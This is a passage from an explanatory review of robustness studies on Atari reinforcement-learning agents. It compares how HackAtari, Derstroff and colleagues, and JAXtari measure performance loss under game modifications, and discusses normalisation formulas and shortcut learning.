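The studies agree closely on the first three but disagree on Boxing, for both pixel and object-state agents. The HackAtari study's neural object-state agent fell from 87 to −35, while none of Derstroff and colleagues' five agents changed by more than 2 points. Training for 40 million frames instead of 200 million could play a part, but it seems more likely that the two studies used different versions of this variation.

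With ten games, the interquartile mean that Derstroff and colleagues use removes most of the effect of Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, the two games where the pixel agent fails. A plain mean of the percentages in the table gives a loss of 18% instead of 7% for the pixel agent, and 12% instead of 4% for ORBiT. ORBiT still loses less, but both agents look noticeably affected.

The formulas also differ. The HackAtari study subtracts the score of random play, while Derstroff and colleagues subtract the lowest possible score. The effect can be large in Boxing, where scores run from −100 to 100. The pixel agent that fell from 99 to −1 when its boxer turned red was no better than random play, so the first formula gives a loss of about 100%. The second gives a loss of about 50%, because the agent kept (−1 + 100) / (99 + 100) of its score. The choice of formula made little difference to the pixel agent's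 7%, however, because in each game that agent either kept nearly all of its score or lost so much that both formulas show a collapse.

Measuring from the lowest possible score also makes agents that never learned a game look better than they are. The transformer with absolute positions averaged −11 in Boxing both before and after the change, so it counts as having kept 100% of its score. In Ms. Pac-Man its score rose from 217, which is below random play, to 413, so it counts as having kept 190%. Its overall loss of 30% is therefore hard to interpret. The simple network's 62% loss is more informative, because that network had learned most of the games it then failed.

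The pixel agent's 7% was measured on ten mostly mild changes. The same agents lost most of their score when Derstroff and colleagues merely shifted the picture.

### JAXtari's modified games

Delfosse and colleagues ran a similar test on 15 of the games they had rewritten for JAXtari. They trained PPO agents on the unmodified games for 10 million steps, with three runs per game, and tested them on modified versions without further training. They measured the change in performance the same way as the HackAtari study. Scores fell in most combinations of game and modification, and rarely improved. On several games, a simpler version or new artwork was enough to make pixel agents fail.

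JAXtari can change games more than memory edits can. In Kangaroo, HackAtari can remove the monkeys, while JAXtari can also move the ladders or subtract points for punching. Testing all the modifications took about two hours on a GPU.

The freedom to change rules and rewards as well as appearance makes the results harder to interpret. If a modification turns a bonus into a penalty, an agent that keeps collecting it hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut, because a person would also collect it until the score dropped. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the goal or the best strategy. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately, but their overall result combines them. They also didn't test human players, so the claim that a modification makes a game easier rests on the designers' judgement.

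JAXtari could also help prevent shortcuts, because researchers can vary the rules and artwork during training with almost no overhead. A Pong agent that sometimes faces a motionless opponent has a reason to follow the ball. Researchers would need to test such an agent on variations it hadn't trained on, because it could learn a separate shortcut for each familiar one. Blüml and colleagues similarly warn that as more researchers use HackAtari, agents may become good at its particular variations without getting better at adapting to new ones.
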